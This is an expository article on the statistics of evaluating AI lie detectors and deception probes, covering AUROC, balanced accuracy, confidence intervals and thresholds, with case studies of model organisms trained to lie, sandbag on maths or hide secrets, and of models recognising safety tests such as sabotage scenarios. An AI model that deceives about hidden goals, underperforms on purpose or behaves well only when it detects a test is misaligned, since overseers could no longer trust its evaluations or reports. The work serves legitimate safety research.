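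Researchers in computer privacy have made this objection most forcefully. They study membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about 0.1% of people and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same balanced accuracy (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.5 = 0.5005), even though A exposes some people with certainty and B is practically useless.

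Attack A's AUROC is barely above chance. Carlini and colleagues put it at about 51%, but counting pairs gives 50.05% if A identifies 0.1% of members and can't order the rest. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate would also be close to chance, at 1.1% for A and 1% for blind guessing. A clearly beats guessing only at much lower false-positive rates. At 0.001%, it would catch about 0.1% of members, 100 times as many as guessing would. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting true-positive rates at false-positive rates such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic scales, which make these low rates visible.

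They found a similar problem with a real attack, which guesses that an image was in the training data (a "member") if the model's error on it is small. Its balanced accuracy was 60%, but it was right about only 48% of the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members. It was much better at recognising non-members, and was right about all of the 1% it rated least likely to be members. At false-positive rates below 20%, it identified members no better than chance.

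Later privacy research has largely accepted the argument. *ImpMIA* (2025) notes that recent work treats the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate as its main metric. It reports two attacks with an AUROC of about 0.81 on the same image data, but one of them fails when the false-positive rate has to be low.

The argument seems to carry over to monitoring AI systems for rare but serious behaviour, since a monitor that constantly raises false alarms is hard to use. But an attacker succeeds by exposing a few people, whereas a lie detector is a defence, so the lies it misses matter too. Suppose a detector catches 5% of lies. If a model lies 100 times and the detector's chances of catching each lie are independent, it will almost certainly catch at least one (1 − 0.95^100 is about 99.4%). But it will probably miss any particular lie, which is a serious problem if a single lie is enough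 to do the damage.

AUROC also has the advantage of not requiring a threshold. Bajwa and Poesio chose it because their two types of probe produce scores with different zero points, so no single threshold would suit both, and a threshold chosen for one type might not work for it on new data. AUROC let them test whether the probes still ranked examples well on new data without also testing whether the thresholds still worked.

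Baker, Bosch and colleagues, in *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics*, defend AUROC against a 2023 critique of its use in predictions about people, such as which students will drop out of school. They argue that most of the critique's complaints are about careless use and would apply to any metric that people rely on alone. AUROC has the same chance level on every dataset, and it isn't distorted by prevalence in the way that accuracy, F1 and kappa are. They agree with the critics that no AUROC, such as 0.7, is "good enough" for every purpose. (They disclose that many of their own papers use AUROC.)

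Baker and colleagues accept that some thresholds matter more than others. One solution they mention is partial AUROC, the area under only the relevant part of the curve. They think this can be better than picking one threshold, because data change after deployment and a model that works across a range of thresholds is more likely to keep working.

AUROC has the same chance level on every dataset, but datasets differ in difficulty, so the claim that AUROC values "can be safely compared" between datasets goes too far. In Bajwa and Poesio's study, the same deception probe (the difference of means averaged over tokens) scored 0.992 on AI Liar and 0.654 on Roleplaying.

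Their main point still seems right, and it suggests reporting AUROC together with the true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate. AUROC uses every case, so it measures more precisely how much information the scores carry, if any. The true-positive rate is closer to what a user of the detector needs to know, but it depends on very few cases. Bajwa and Poesio's combined deception data contains 398 honest answers, so a 1% false-positive rate allows at most three false alarms, and the fourth most suspicious honest answer sets the threshold. On fresh data of the same kind, the false-positive rate at that threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.2%. With fewer than 100 negatives, a single false alarm exceeds 1%, which is why Bajwa and Poesio give no such figure for the held-back facts.

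A low false-positive rate also doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that privacy researchers' preferred metric doesn't account for how rare members usually are. When positives are rare enough, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

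## Confidence intervals, claims of "near chance", and how to word a result

Gaps in balanced accuracy and AUROC both need a confidence interval, because another sample of lies and honest answers would give slightly different figures.

### The standard error of balanced accuracy

The two rates in balanced accuracy come from separate classes, so its standard error depends on how many cases there are in each:

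standard error = ½ × √(TPR × (1 − TPR) / P + TNR × (1 − TNR) / N),

where P is the number of positives and N the number of negatives. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

The lie detector in the opening example has rates of 0.70 and 0.50 on 100 cases each, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.60. The formula gives a standard error of 0.034 and an interval from 0.53 to 0.67. The chance level of 0.50 is fixed and adds no uncertainty, so the gap over chance is 0.10, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.17. The data are compatible with a detector that is barely better than guessing and with one that is fairly good.

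The smaller class largely determines the width of the interval. Here are four test sets for a classifier whose rates are both near 0.5:

| Positives | Negatives | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | ±0.05 |
| 40 | 360 | ±0.08 |
| 20 | 380 | ±0.11 |
| 20 | 10,000 | ±0.11 |

The first three sets all have 400 cases, but the third set's interval is more than twice as wide as the first's. Adding thousands of negatives to the third set hardly narrows its interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only 20 positives.

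The formula fails when a rate is close to 0 or 1. Suppose a detector catches all 20 lies in a test set and wrongly flags 38 of 380 honest answers. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95. Since TPR × (1 − TPR) is zero, the formula includes no uncertainty about the true-positive rate and gives an interval from 0.93 to 0.97. That interval is too narrow, because a detector that misses one lie in ten on average would catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

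The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for a single rate, runs from 0.84 to 1 for 20 out of 20, and from 0.87 to 0.93 for the true-negative rate. Combining the two intervals means squaring the distance from each rate to its lower limit, adding the squares, taking the square root and halving it. Subtracting the result from 0.95 gives a lower limit of 0.87. The same steps with the upper limits, adding to 0.95 instead of subtracting, give an upper limit of 0.96.

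### Intervals for AUROC

With 200 lies and 200 honest answers, AUROC is an average over 40,000 pairs. Each answer appears in 200 of those pairs, so treating AUROC as a proportion of 40,000 independent cases would be a mistake.

The most flexible solution is the bootstrap, which Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends to students of engineering and computer science as their default. For AUROC it works like this:

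1. Draw 200 scores at random from the 200 lies, putting each one back after drawing it. Some lies will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same with the 200 honest answers.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the resampled scores.
4. Repeat the first three steps, typically 10,000 times.
5. Sort the results. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

The resampled AUROCs vary about as much as AUROCs from new test sets would, if the original cases are representative. The same method works for balanced accuracy, the true-positive rate at a fixed threshold, and most other metrics.

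The DeLong method needs no resampling. For each lie, find the share of honest answers that it outscores, counting ties as half. For each honest answer, find the share of lies that outscore it. Then

standard error = √(variance of the lies' shares / m + variance of the honest answers' shares / n),

where m and n are the numbers of lies and honest answers. In the six-answer example used to introduce AUROC, the lies' shares are 1, 0.67 and 0.5, and the honest answers' shares are 0.33, 0.83 and 1. The standard error is 0.25, so the interval around 0.72 runs from 0.24 to 1.21. An AUROC can't exceed 1, which is a sign that six answers are too few for the method.

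The bootstrap can understate uncertainty when the test set is small. If every lie outscores every honest answer, the same is true in every resample, so the interval runs from 1 to 1. This may partly explain some of the [1.00, 1.00] intervals for Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes, since that test had fewer than 100 honest answers.

Near chance, the confidence interval for AUROC is about 15% wider than the one for balanced accuracy. With 200 cases in each class, the AUROC interval is ±0.057. But if the scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, AUROC is also about 41% further above 0.5 than balanced accuracy is. A researcher who uses only yes/no verdicts therefore needs about 50% more cases to establish the same weak signal than one who uses the scores.

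Comparing two classifiers requires an interval for the difference between their scores. Williams points to the DeLong test, which handles two AUROCs measured on the same cases, and to the bootstrap, in which the researcher scores both classifiers on each resample and records the difference. The bootstrap also suits a gap over a stronger baseline, such as the rule "choose the longer solution" in Barkhordar and Thapa's study. Unlike a chance level of 0.5, that baseline's score is estimated from the test set.

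These intervals all reflect only the chance variation in which test cases the researcher collected. They treat the probe as fixed. A probe trained on different examples, or on answers to a different system prompt, might score far outside the interval.

### Cases that come in groups

Every formula so far assumes that the cases are independent. Krishnamachari describes a student who simulates a million data packets travelling through a network and reports a tiny standard error. If all the packets came from a single run, the student has a million measurements of that one run, and they are not independent. Treating them as independent is called pseudoreplication.

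Williams gives an example from a study of caged mice, in which classifiers decided whether a particular mouse was visible in each second of video. The test set had 20,343 cases, but they came from only 176 combinations of a mouse and a two-minute clip. A mouse hidden in a tube is probably still there a second later. Williams therefore averaged the scores within each combination and analysed the 176 averages. If the seconds within each clip had been perfectly correlated, counting them separately would have made the standard error about eleven times too small.

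Data on language models often have the same structure. Researchers may ask a model the same question ten times, or have several models judge one text (the problem with counting cases in Bai and colleagues' authorship task), or run a probe on every step of a long transcript. If groups have k cases each, and two cases from the same group have a correlation of ρ, the true standard error of an average is larger than the naive one by a factor of

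√(1 + (k − 1) × ρ).

With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, the standard error is 2.3 times what it would be if all the answers were independent, so 200 answers to 20 questions carry about as much information as 36 independent answers. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, cites Evan Miller's estimate that standard errors for language-model evaluations can more than triple once researchers account for repeated answers to the same question.

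Drawing many steps from the same transcript can have an even larger effect on the interval. Suppose a monitor labels 2,000 steps from 50 transcripts, 25 from tests and 25 from real use. Treating the steps as independent gives an interval of about ±0.02 for a balanced accuracy near 0.5. If the monitor tends to give every step of a transcript the same label, the correct interval is close to ±0.14.

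Resampling whole groups fixes this. In each round of the bootstrap, the researcher draws 25 test transcripts and 25 real ones with replacement, keeps all the steps of each, and recalculates the metric. A transcript drawn twice contributes its steps twice. This preserves the correlation between steps in the same transcript, however strong it is. A simpler option is to give each transcript one score, such as the average over its steps, and use the ordinary methods on those scores. The result then measures how well the monitor classifies transcripts instead of steps.

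Resampling groups doesn't always widen the interval. In many deception datasets, each question has both an honest and a deceptive answer. Suppose a probe sees both answers to 200 questions. It flags both answers to 80 of them, only the lie for 50, only the honest answer for 20, and neither for 50. Its balanced accuracy is 0.575, with an interval of ±0.048 from the formula for independent cases but about ±0.040 from resampling whole questions. The second interval is narrower because some questions make the probe flag both answers, which raises the true and false positive rates equally and so cancels out in balanced accuracy.

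The bootstrap also needs enough groups. Krishnamachari warns that bootstrap intervals become too narrow with fewer than about eight groups. A researcher who has thousands of answers from only five system prompts can say little about how a probe would perform on a sixth prompt.

### Showing that a classifier is at chance

Researchers sometimes want to claim that a classifier has no useful ability, which a non-significant result can't establish. Krishnamachari recommends the approach that statisticians use to show that two treatments are equivalent:

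1. Before looking at the data, state the smallest gap over chance that would matter. This is the margin.
2. Calculate the 95% interval for the gap.
3. Claim chance performance only if the whole interval lies inside the margin, on both sides of zero.

Suppose a gap of five percentage points from chance would matter. A result then counts as near chance only if the confidence interval for accuracy fits between 45% and 55%. If a model answers 52% of 50 balanced items correctly, the interval runs from roughly 38% to 66%, so the model might be guessing or might be right nearly two-thirds of the time. If it answers 52% of 2,000 items correctly, the interval is roughly 50% to 54%, which fits inside the margin.

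On 10,000 items, an accuracy of 52% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 53%. The model would then be significantly better than chance, but by too little to matter in practice.

A narrower margin requires many more items. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, a researcher needs about 1,050 independent, balanced items for an 80% probability that the whole confidence interval falls within five points of chance. For a margin of two points, the number is about 6,600.

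Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because afterwards they can always find one that fits. Krishnamachari suggests basing the margin on something substantive, such as a service requirement or a known level of noise. Williams discusses a Bayesian version called the region of practical equivalence. Researchers calculate the probability that the true difference falls inside the region, and declare equivalence only if that probability is high, for example 95%.

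Williams applies it to two of the classifiers in the mouse study, a logistic regression and a small neural network. An ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.38), and the estimated effect was small enough to count as negligible. But the probability that the two were practically equivalent was 66%. Williams concludes that the data can't show whether they are equivalent or different. A researcher who relied on the p-value might have called them equally good.

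Even a narrow interval around 0.5 is only evidence about one classifier and one way of using it. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 may only reflect a badly placed threshold, so a claim that a model can't tell two kinds of text apart needs an interval for AUROC or for accuracy on pairs. A probe on the model's activations might also find a difference that the model's answers don't reveal.

### The UK AISI alignment case study

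Researchers who build tests of AI behaviour often hope to find that a model can tell a test from real use no better than chance. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only when tested, so its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of what it would do in real use.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) describe an attempt to build such tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. They wanted to know whether models working as research assistants inside an AI company would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but how strong this evidence is depends partly on whether the models recognised the tests.

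AISI's tests build on Petri, an open-source tool in which one language model plays the user and invents the outputs of software tools for the model being tested. The original version could be unconvincing, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake outputs. AISI's version imitates Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, including its tools and the pattern of its requests.

To check how realistic their simulation was, Souly and colleagues collected real Claude Code sessions by AISI staff. They had a language model summarise the task in each session and ran those tasks through the simulation, so the real and simulated sessions had similar tasks but different environments. They then showed a model one transcript of each kind, in random order, and asked which was more likely to come from an evaluation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

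Most of the models scored below 50%. The best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, reached 62%. Souly and colleagues describe this as "near-chance accuracy" for all models, though they ran the comparison only on the study's three Claude models, not on its fourth model, GPT-5.

They don't state how many pairs the models judged, or give an interval for the 62%. The interval would depend heavily on the number of pairs:

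| Independent pairs | 95% interval for 62% |
|---|---|
| 50 | 49% to 75% |
| 100 | 52% to 72% |
| 200 | 55% to 69% |
| 1,000 | 59% to 65% |

With 50 pairs, Opus 4.5 could have been guessing, but its true accuracy could also have been as high as 75%. With 200 or more, it could almost certainly tell the transcripts apart to some extent. No number of pairs would make 62% good evidence that its accuracy was within ten points of chance, because the confidence interval always contains the estimate, which is 12 points above chance. Souly and colleagues didn't set a margin for "near chance". Their more cautious wording, that the models "fail to reliably distinguish" the transcripts, fits the result better.

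Pairwise accuracy estimates AUROC, and under the normal assumption an AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of at most 0.59 on single transcripts. Souly and colleagues also tested single transcripts by loading each one into a model's context and asking whether it came from an evaluation. The models answered "evaluation" at similar rates for the real sessions and the simulated versions. This supports the claim of realism, but they again don't report the number of transcripts.

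### What a score below chance can mean

The simplest explanation for a score below 50% is luck. A guessing model will score below 50% about half the time, so two models scoring 47% or 48% would be unremarkable. With 200 independent pairs, though, a guessing model would score below 43% only about one time in 50.

A score well below chance means the model can distinguish the transcripts but attaches the wrong labels, as some models did with code in Barkhordar and Thapa's study. A model that is right 38% of the time therefore separates the transcripts as well as one that is right 62% of the time. It might consistently treat some feature of real sessions as a sign of simulation.

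A model that scored 38% at telling tests from real use would be no more reassuring than one that scored 62%. If it mistakes real use for a test, it may still behave differently in the two settings. A claim of "near chance" therefore needs a margin on both sides of 50%. Averaging over models can also hide the problem, because one model at 62% and another at 38% average 50%. The same can happen within one model if it is usually right about some kinds of task and usually wrong about others.

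The models in AISI's test may also have responded to something other than realism. All the real sessions came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. When Opus 4.1 was the judge, for example, the two transcripts came from different models as well as different environments, and differences in writing style could have raised or lowered its score. Only Sonnet 4.5 judged pairs in which it had written both transcripts, so its result is the easiest to interpret.

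### The scenarios that models still recognised

The near-chance result applies to ordinary coding tasks. The safety findings come from different scenarios, in which a model could sabotage research, such as while helping to reduce self-preservation in a future model. All three Claude models identified these scenarios as more test-like than the real sessions. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a summary of the work, says models can still "reliably distinguish" the scenarios when asked.

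AISI's simulation improved these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 rated them as less test-like than scenarios from the original Petri in 74% of comparisons. That is 24 points above chance, but it shows only that AISI's simulation is more realistic than the original.

Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as fake tool outputs, from awareness that comes from the task. Models often cited the sensitivity and high stakes of a sabotage scenario as reasons for thinking it was a test. Souly and colleagues argue that this may be partly unavoidable but needn't invalidate the tests. If a company really gave a model such a task, the model would presumably be just as suspicious, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative.

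The argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test it because the real sessions were benign coding work. A model could succeed by labelling the more dramatic transcript as the test. A fairer comparison would need real transcripts of equally sensitive tasks, which may not exist yet. Without them, we can't conclude from the results for ordinary tasks that models would mistake the sabotage scenarios for real use.

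How often a model mentions being tested is also poor evidence of how well it can recognise a test. Across the test scenarios, Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly, Opus 4.5 was at least as good as Sonnet 4.5 at recognising tests.

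### How to word a result

Krishnamachari's advice for reporting any comparison is to put the size of the effect first, then its interval, then the conditions under which it holds, and the significance test last. For a classifier, a suitable order is:

1. the metric and its value
2. the chance level
3. the gap over chance
4. the 95% interval for the gap
5. the number of cases in each class, and of independent groups if there are fewer groups than cases
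6. how the researchers set the threshold
7. the p-value, if they want one

For the lie detector in the opening example, a paper might say:

> The detector distinguished lies from honest answers significantly better than chance (p = 0.006).

If the researchers had fixed the threshold before the test, they could write instead:

> The detector had a balanced accuracy of 0.60, which is 0.10 above the chance level of 0.50 (95% interval for the gap 0.03 to 0.17, two-sided p = 0.006). We tested it on 100 lies and 100 honest answers, at a threshold of 0.5 that we fixed in advance. It caught 70% of lies and wrongly flagged 50% of honest answers.

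The new version is longer, but a reader can see that the detector is weak, the estimate is imprecise, and half of honest answers would trigger a false alarm. An AUROC result has no threshold to explain, so the last sentence can instead give the true-positive rate at a stated low false-positive rate.

A claim of chance performance needs the margin as well:

> The model picked out the simulated transcript in 51% of 2,000 independent pairs, 1 point above the 50% expected by chance (95% interval for the difference −1 to 3 points). The whole interval is within the 5-point margin we set before the test.

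Current publication rules don't require this much. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires a checklist with each paper, and the 2026 version asks whether authors report suitable error bars or other information about statistical significance. Its guidelines ask authors to state what source of variation the bars capture, how they were calculated, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. This last point matters because the lie detector's error bar would be ±0.034 for one standard error and ±0.066 for a 95% interval. The guidelines also warn against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, like the AUROC of 1.21 above.

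However, authors may answer "yes" if their main results come with error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, so a paper that reports only "significantly better than chance" could satisfy this item. They may also answer "no" if they justify it. Williams adds that the item mainly concerns separate error bars for each method, which ignore the precision gained by comparing methods on the same cases.

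Chandrahas's evalci is a free Python library that takes a table with one row per test item and prints a one-line comparison of two language models. The line gives the difference in their scores, its 95% interval, the p-value and the number of items. The library can also resample whole groups and estimate how many items a study needs. Chandrahas doesn't describe any function for balanced accuracy or AUROC, so researchers would have to calculate those intervals themselves or use other tools, such as the roc.test function in R.

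The library's own case study shows how easy it is to fall back on verdicts about significance. Chandrahas compared nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions and reported that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking weren't significant after correction for multiple tests. The smallest was 0.8 percentage points, between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The published accuracies give it an uncorrected 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.5 points. A reader choosing between the models can learn from that interval, but not from the verdict, that the difference is probably no larger than 1.5 points.

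## How much weight a given gap can bear

Suppose a lie detector has a balanced accuracy of 0.65, with a narrow confidence interval and a threshold the researchers fixed in advance. Its gap of 0.15 over chance is then well established. To interpret one of its flags, a reader still needs to know how common lies are, which kind of error the detector makes more often, and whether the "lies" in the test set really were lies.

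The study by Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute is a good case for working through these questions. Its results range from chance to nearly perfect, and it discusses what a lie detector would have to achieve to be useful.

### Prompted and trained lies

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **The chain-of-thought judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro. It reads the conversation, including the reasoning that the model writes before answering (its chain of thought), and grades its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. It doesn't see the system prompt, which might contain an instruction to lie.
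- **The Apollo probe** follows a 2025 design by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. It trains on unfinished facts, as Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes did.
- **The Did-You-Lie (DYL) probe** is the study's own invention. The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no".
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** uses the model's yes/no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions.

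The researchers first tested the detectors on prompted lies. They asked 31 open-weight models (which anyone can download) trivia questions under 64 system prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. The models had between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

They then trained two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to make 13 model organisms, each of which hides one of seven behaviours. One organism makes up academic citations when asked about AI safety, another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and another secretly assumes that the user is a woman. Each discusses its behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its answer. The test questions cover the hidden behaviour and similar things the organism has no reason to lie about, such as whether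 it knows the user's hair colour.

These are the median scores of the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms.

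The paper says its figures for prompted lies come from the same base models as the organisms, but those figures don't quite match the results it lists by model. In that list, the DYL probe scores 0.93 and 0.88 on the two Qwen models, and the unrelated-questions classifier scores 0.76 and 0.80. The DYL probe's fall may therefore be larger than the table suggests, and the classifier's smaller, though both are still large.

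The paper gives no confidence intervals for the medians. The error bars in its chart are standard errors across the organisms in each group, and the sandbagging group (the organisms that do badly at maths on purpose) has only two. A 95% interval calculated from two values extends almost 13 standard errors on either side of their mean. The gender test has only 78 questions about the secret and 80 controls, so the interval for a single organism could be as wide as ±0.08 if each question counts as one independent case. The gap between 0.52 and 0.50 is too small to justify ranking the Apollo probe above the unrelated-questions classifier.

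To find out why scores fell, the researchers took a Qwen model without the training and instructed it to keep the user's gender secret. The DYL probe scored 0.85, so the training seems to be why its score fell. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of secret even without the training.

### The effect of a strict threshold

The Apollo and DYL probes have the same median AUROC on the trained organisms, yet one is close to chance in balanced accuracy and the other isn't. The thresholds may explain much of this. For every detector except the judge, the researchers set the threshold so that it flagged 1% of a model's answers to Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. (The judge's threshold was a grade of 8, which they picked without tuning.)

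If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.75 has a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold. At a 1% false-positive rate, the same detector catches about 9% of lies and has a balanced accuracy of only 0.54. The Apollo probe's 0.52 is therefore roughly what we'd expect if its scores are fairly informative but its threshold is so strict that it misses most lies.

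EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published a more extreme example after entering a lie-detection competition in July 2026. On one set of Qwen transcripts, the organisers' version of the DYL probe had an AUROC of 0.854 and a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500. (Averaged over six combinations of model and dataset, it scored 0.565 and 0.502, so it was usually poor by either measure.)

The lower figure still matters, because setting a better threshold requires labelled lies of the right kind, and an auditor who suspects a new model of hiding something won't have any. Balanced accuracy at a threshold set on ordinary answers estimates the performance the auditor would get today, while AUROC estimates what the scores could provide if somebody found a way to set a better threshold.

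A wrong threshold can also go unnoticed. Apollo Research reported that its probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The described method averages the probe's scores over each answer's tokens and sets the threshold at the score that 1% of ordinary answers exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceeded. With the threshold corrected, the true-positive rate on the Roleplaying dataset fell to 73.2%.

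Pooling can make a threshold too lenient. Suppose 97 of 100 ordinary answers have 200 low-scoring tokens each, and the other three have five high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens are less than 0.1% of the total, so the pooled threshold falls among the low scores. All three short answers exceed it, so the real false-positive rate is 3%.

The correction doesn't affect the probe's scores or its AUROC. The probe still catches 73.2% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate, which is far above chance, so a significance test would give the same result before and after. But the share of lies it misses rises from 4% to 27%. This finding rests on Cooney and colleagues' reimplementation and their reading of the code, but it fits a warning in Apollo's own paper that small choices, such as which layer to probe, could change the true-positive rate a lot.

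### Two standards for a lie detector

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detection, which need very different amounts of evidence.

Under the weak hope, a lie detector is one tool among several in an audit. A moderate signal is enough, because investigators can combine it with other evidence, such as the findings of AI agents that search for hidden goals. A detector that responds to misbehaviour in general, rather than to lying specifically, can also point investigators to the right transcripts.

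Under the strong hope, a lie detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, even if the model is trying to mislead. The paper's example is the claim that, with at least 95% probability, a model does not believe it has a particular goal. A developer might rely on such a claim to argue that a model is safe to release.

It is reasonable to care about either a model's behaviour or its awareness of its goal. People want to prevent harmful behaviour whatever the model believes, and a model could have a bad goal without being aware of it. But the most dangerous plans may require a model to know its goal and pursue it consistently across many conversations. A single harmful action could be a mistake, but evidence that the model knew what it was doing would suggest that it will try again.

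The researchers conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach and the weak hope is plausible. Even on prompted lies, the best detector of this kind on GLM 5.1, one of the most capable models they tested, had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which they consider insufficient.

### What one verdict does to the odds

Before seeing a detector's verdict, an investigator has some idea of how likely an answer is to be a lie, called the prior probability. It is easiest to update as odds, the probability that the answer is a lie divided by the probability that it isn't. A probability of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 1 to 19.

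Bayes' theorem says that a flag multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a flag if the answer is a lie divided by the probability of a flag if it is honest:

odds after a flag = odds before × TPR / FPR.

If a detector is equally accurate on lies and honest answers, its true-positive rate equals its balanced accuracy b and its false-positive rate is 1 − b, so the likelihood ratio is b / (1 − b). At a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the ratio is 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9. Odds of 1 to 19 then become 1.9 to 19, a probability of about 9%.

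| Balanced accuracy | Likelihood ratio | After a flag, from 5% | After a flag, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1.08 | 5.4% | 52% |
| 0.65 | 1.9 | 9% | 65% |
| 0.82 | 4.6 | 19% | 82% |
| 0.91 | 10 | 35% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.997 | 332 | 95% | 99.7% |

If the prior probability of dishonesty is 5%, an answer is still much more likely to be honest than dishonest even after the judge, with its balanced accuracy of 0.82, flags it. To be 95% confident that a flagged answer is dishonest, a reader needs a classifier with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 if the prior is 50%, or about 0.997 if it is 5%.

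Even showing that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.3% would be hard. To be 95% confident of it, researchers would need to test the detector on roughly 1,000 independent honest answers and get no false alarms. They would also need to be sure that nearly every answer labelled honest really was honest.

Few detectors have equal error rates, and balanced accuracy alone doesn't determine what a flag is worth. Detectors E and F, which illustrated what one balanced accuracy can hide, both scored 0.65. E caught 95% of lies and wrongly flagged 65% of honest answers, while F caught 31% and wrongly flagged 1%. Here is what their verdicts do to a prior of 5%:

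| Detector | Probability of a lie after a flag | Probability of a lie after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| E | 7% | 0.7% |
| Equal error rates | 9% | 2.8% |
| F | 62% | 3.5% |

The absence of a flag from F tells an investigator very little, though, because F misses most lies.

A claim that a model is not hiding a goal depends on what it means when a detector raises no flag. Thresholds that flag 1% of ordinary answers are better suited to finding lies than to ruling them out. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that an answer is a lie, and wants the absence of a flag to reduce that to 5%. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector would have to catch 95% of lies. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, evaluated six detectors on four models, with cut-offs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught more than 47% of the lies. If a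 detector that catches 47% raises no flag, the probability of a lie falls only from 50% to about 35%.

### When lies are rare

Suppose a detector has a true-positive rate of 0.99 and a false-positive rate of 0.01, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are lies, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 99 of the 1,098 flags, about 9%, are correct.

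The likelihood ratio of 99 raises the probability of a lie from 0.1% to 9%, which is still low because the prior was very low. An automatic response to every flag, such as shutting the model down, would be a mistake about ten times out of eleven.

The same detector would be excellent for deciding what to read. Investigators who check the 1,098 flagged answers will find 99 of the 100 lies while reading about 1% of the material. Even Detector F would help, because it would flag about 1,030 answers, 31 of them lies, whereas 1,030 answers chosen at random would contain about one. Investigators would have to read about 33 answers for each lie they found, which is worthwhile if the lie conceals sabotage but far too much work if it concerns a trivia question.

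Prevalence is often the least certain number in this calculation. Balanced test sets are a sensible way to measure a detector's error rates, but they don't show how often a deployed model lies. A paper that reports the share of flags that are correct on a balanced test set will make the detector look far more trustworthy than it would be in use. For F, that share is 97% when half the answers are lies and 3% when one in 1,000 is.

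### Combining many weak verdicts

Repeated independent verdicts can turn a small gap above chance into strong evidence. Suppose each verdict is right 55% of the time, and an investigator takes the majority of 101 independent verdicts on the same question. The number of correct verdicts averages 55.6, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer verdicts are correct, which is about one standard deviation below the average, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 verdicts, it is right 99.9% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem describes this effect.

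If a detector has equal error rates and a balanced accuracy of b, each independent flag multiplies the odds of dishonesty by b / (1 − b), and each independent verdict of "honest" divides them by the same amount. To raise a prior of 5% above 95%, flags would have to outnumber "honest" verdicts by 10 if b is 0.65, and by 30 if b is 0.55.

A simple majority is the wrong rule for a detector with a strict threshold. Suppose an auditor asks a model 100 questions about a suspected secret, and the model either lies every time or never does. Detector F would flag about 31 answers from a lying model and about one from an honest model, so a majority rule would miss the lying model. If the verdicts are independent, an honest model would get six or more flags in about one in 2,000 audits, so six flags would be strong evidence of lying.

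All of this assumes that the verdicts are independent, which is unlikely when they concern a single model. Under the formula for grouped cases, 101 verdicts with a pairwise correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to only about nine independent ones. The majority is then right about 62% of the time instead of 84%. Adding more verdicts hardly helps, because at that correlation no number of them is equivalent to more than ten independent ones.

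Errors might be correlated for several reasons. Rerunning a probe that always gives the same score to the same answer adds no information. Scoring different answers from the same model is better, but those answers share whatever is unusual about that model. The DYL probe lost much of its signal when researchers trained Qwen to keep a secret, and asking the trained model more questions wouldn't undo the effect of the training.

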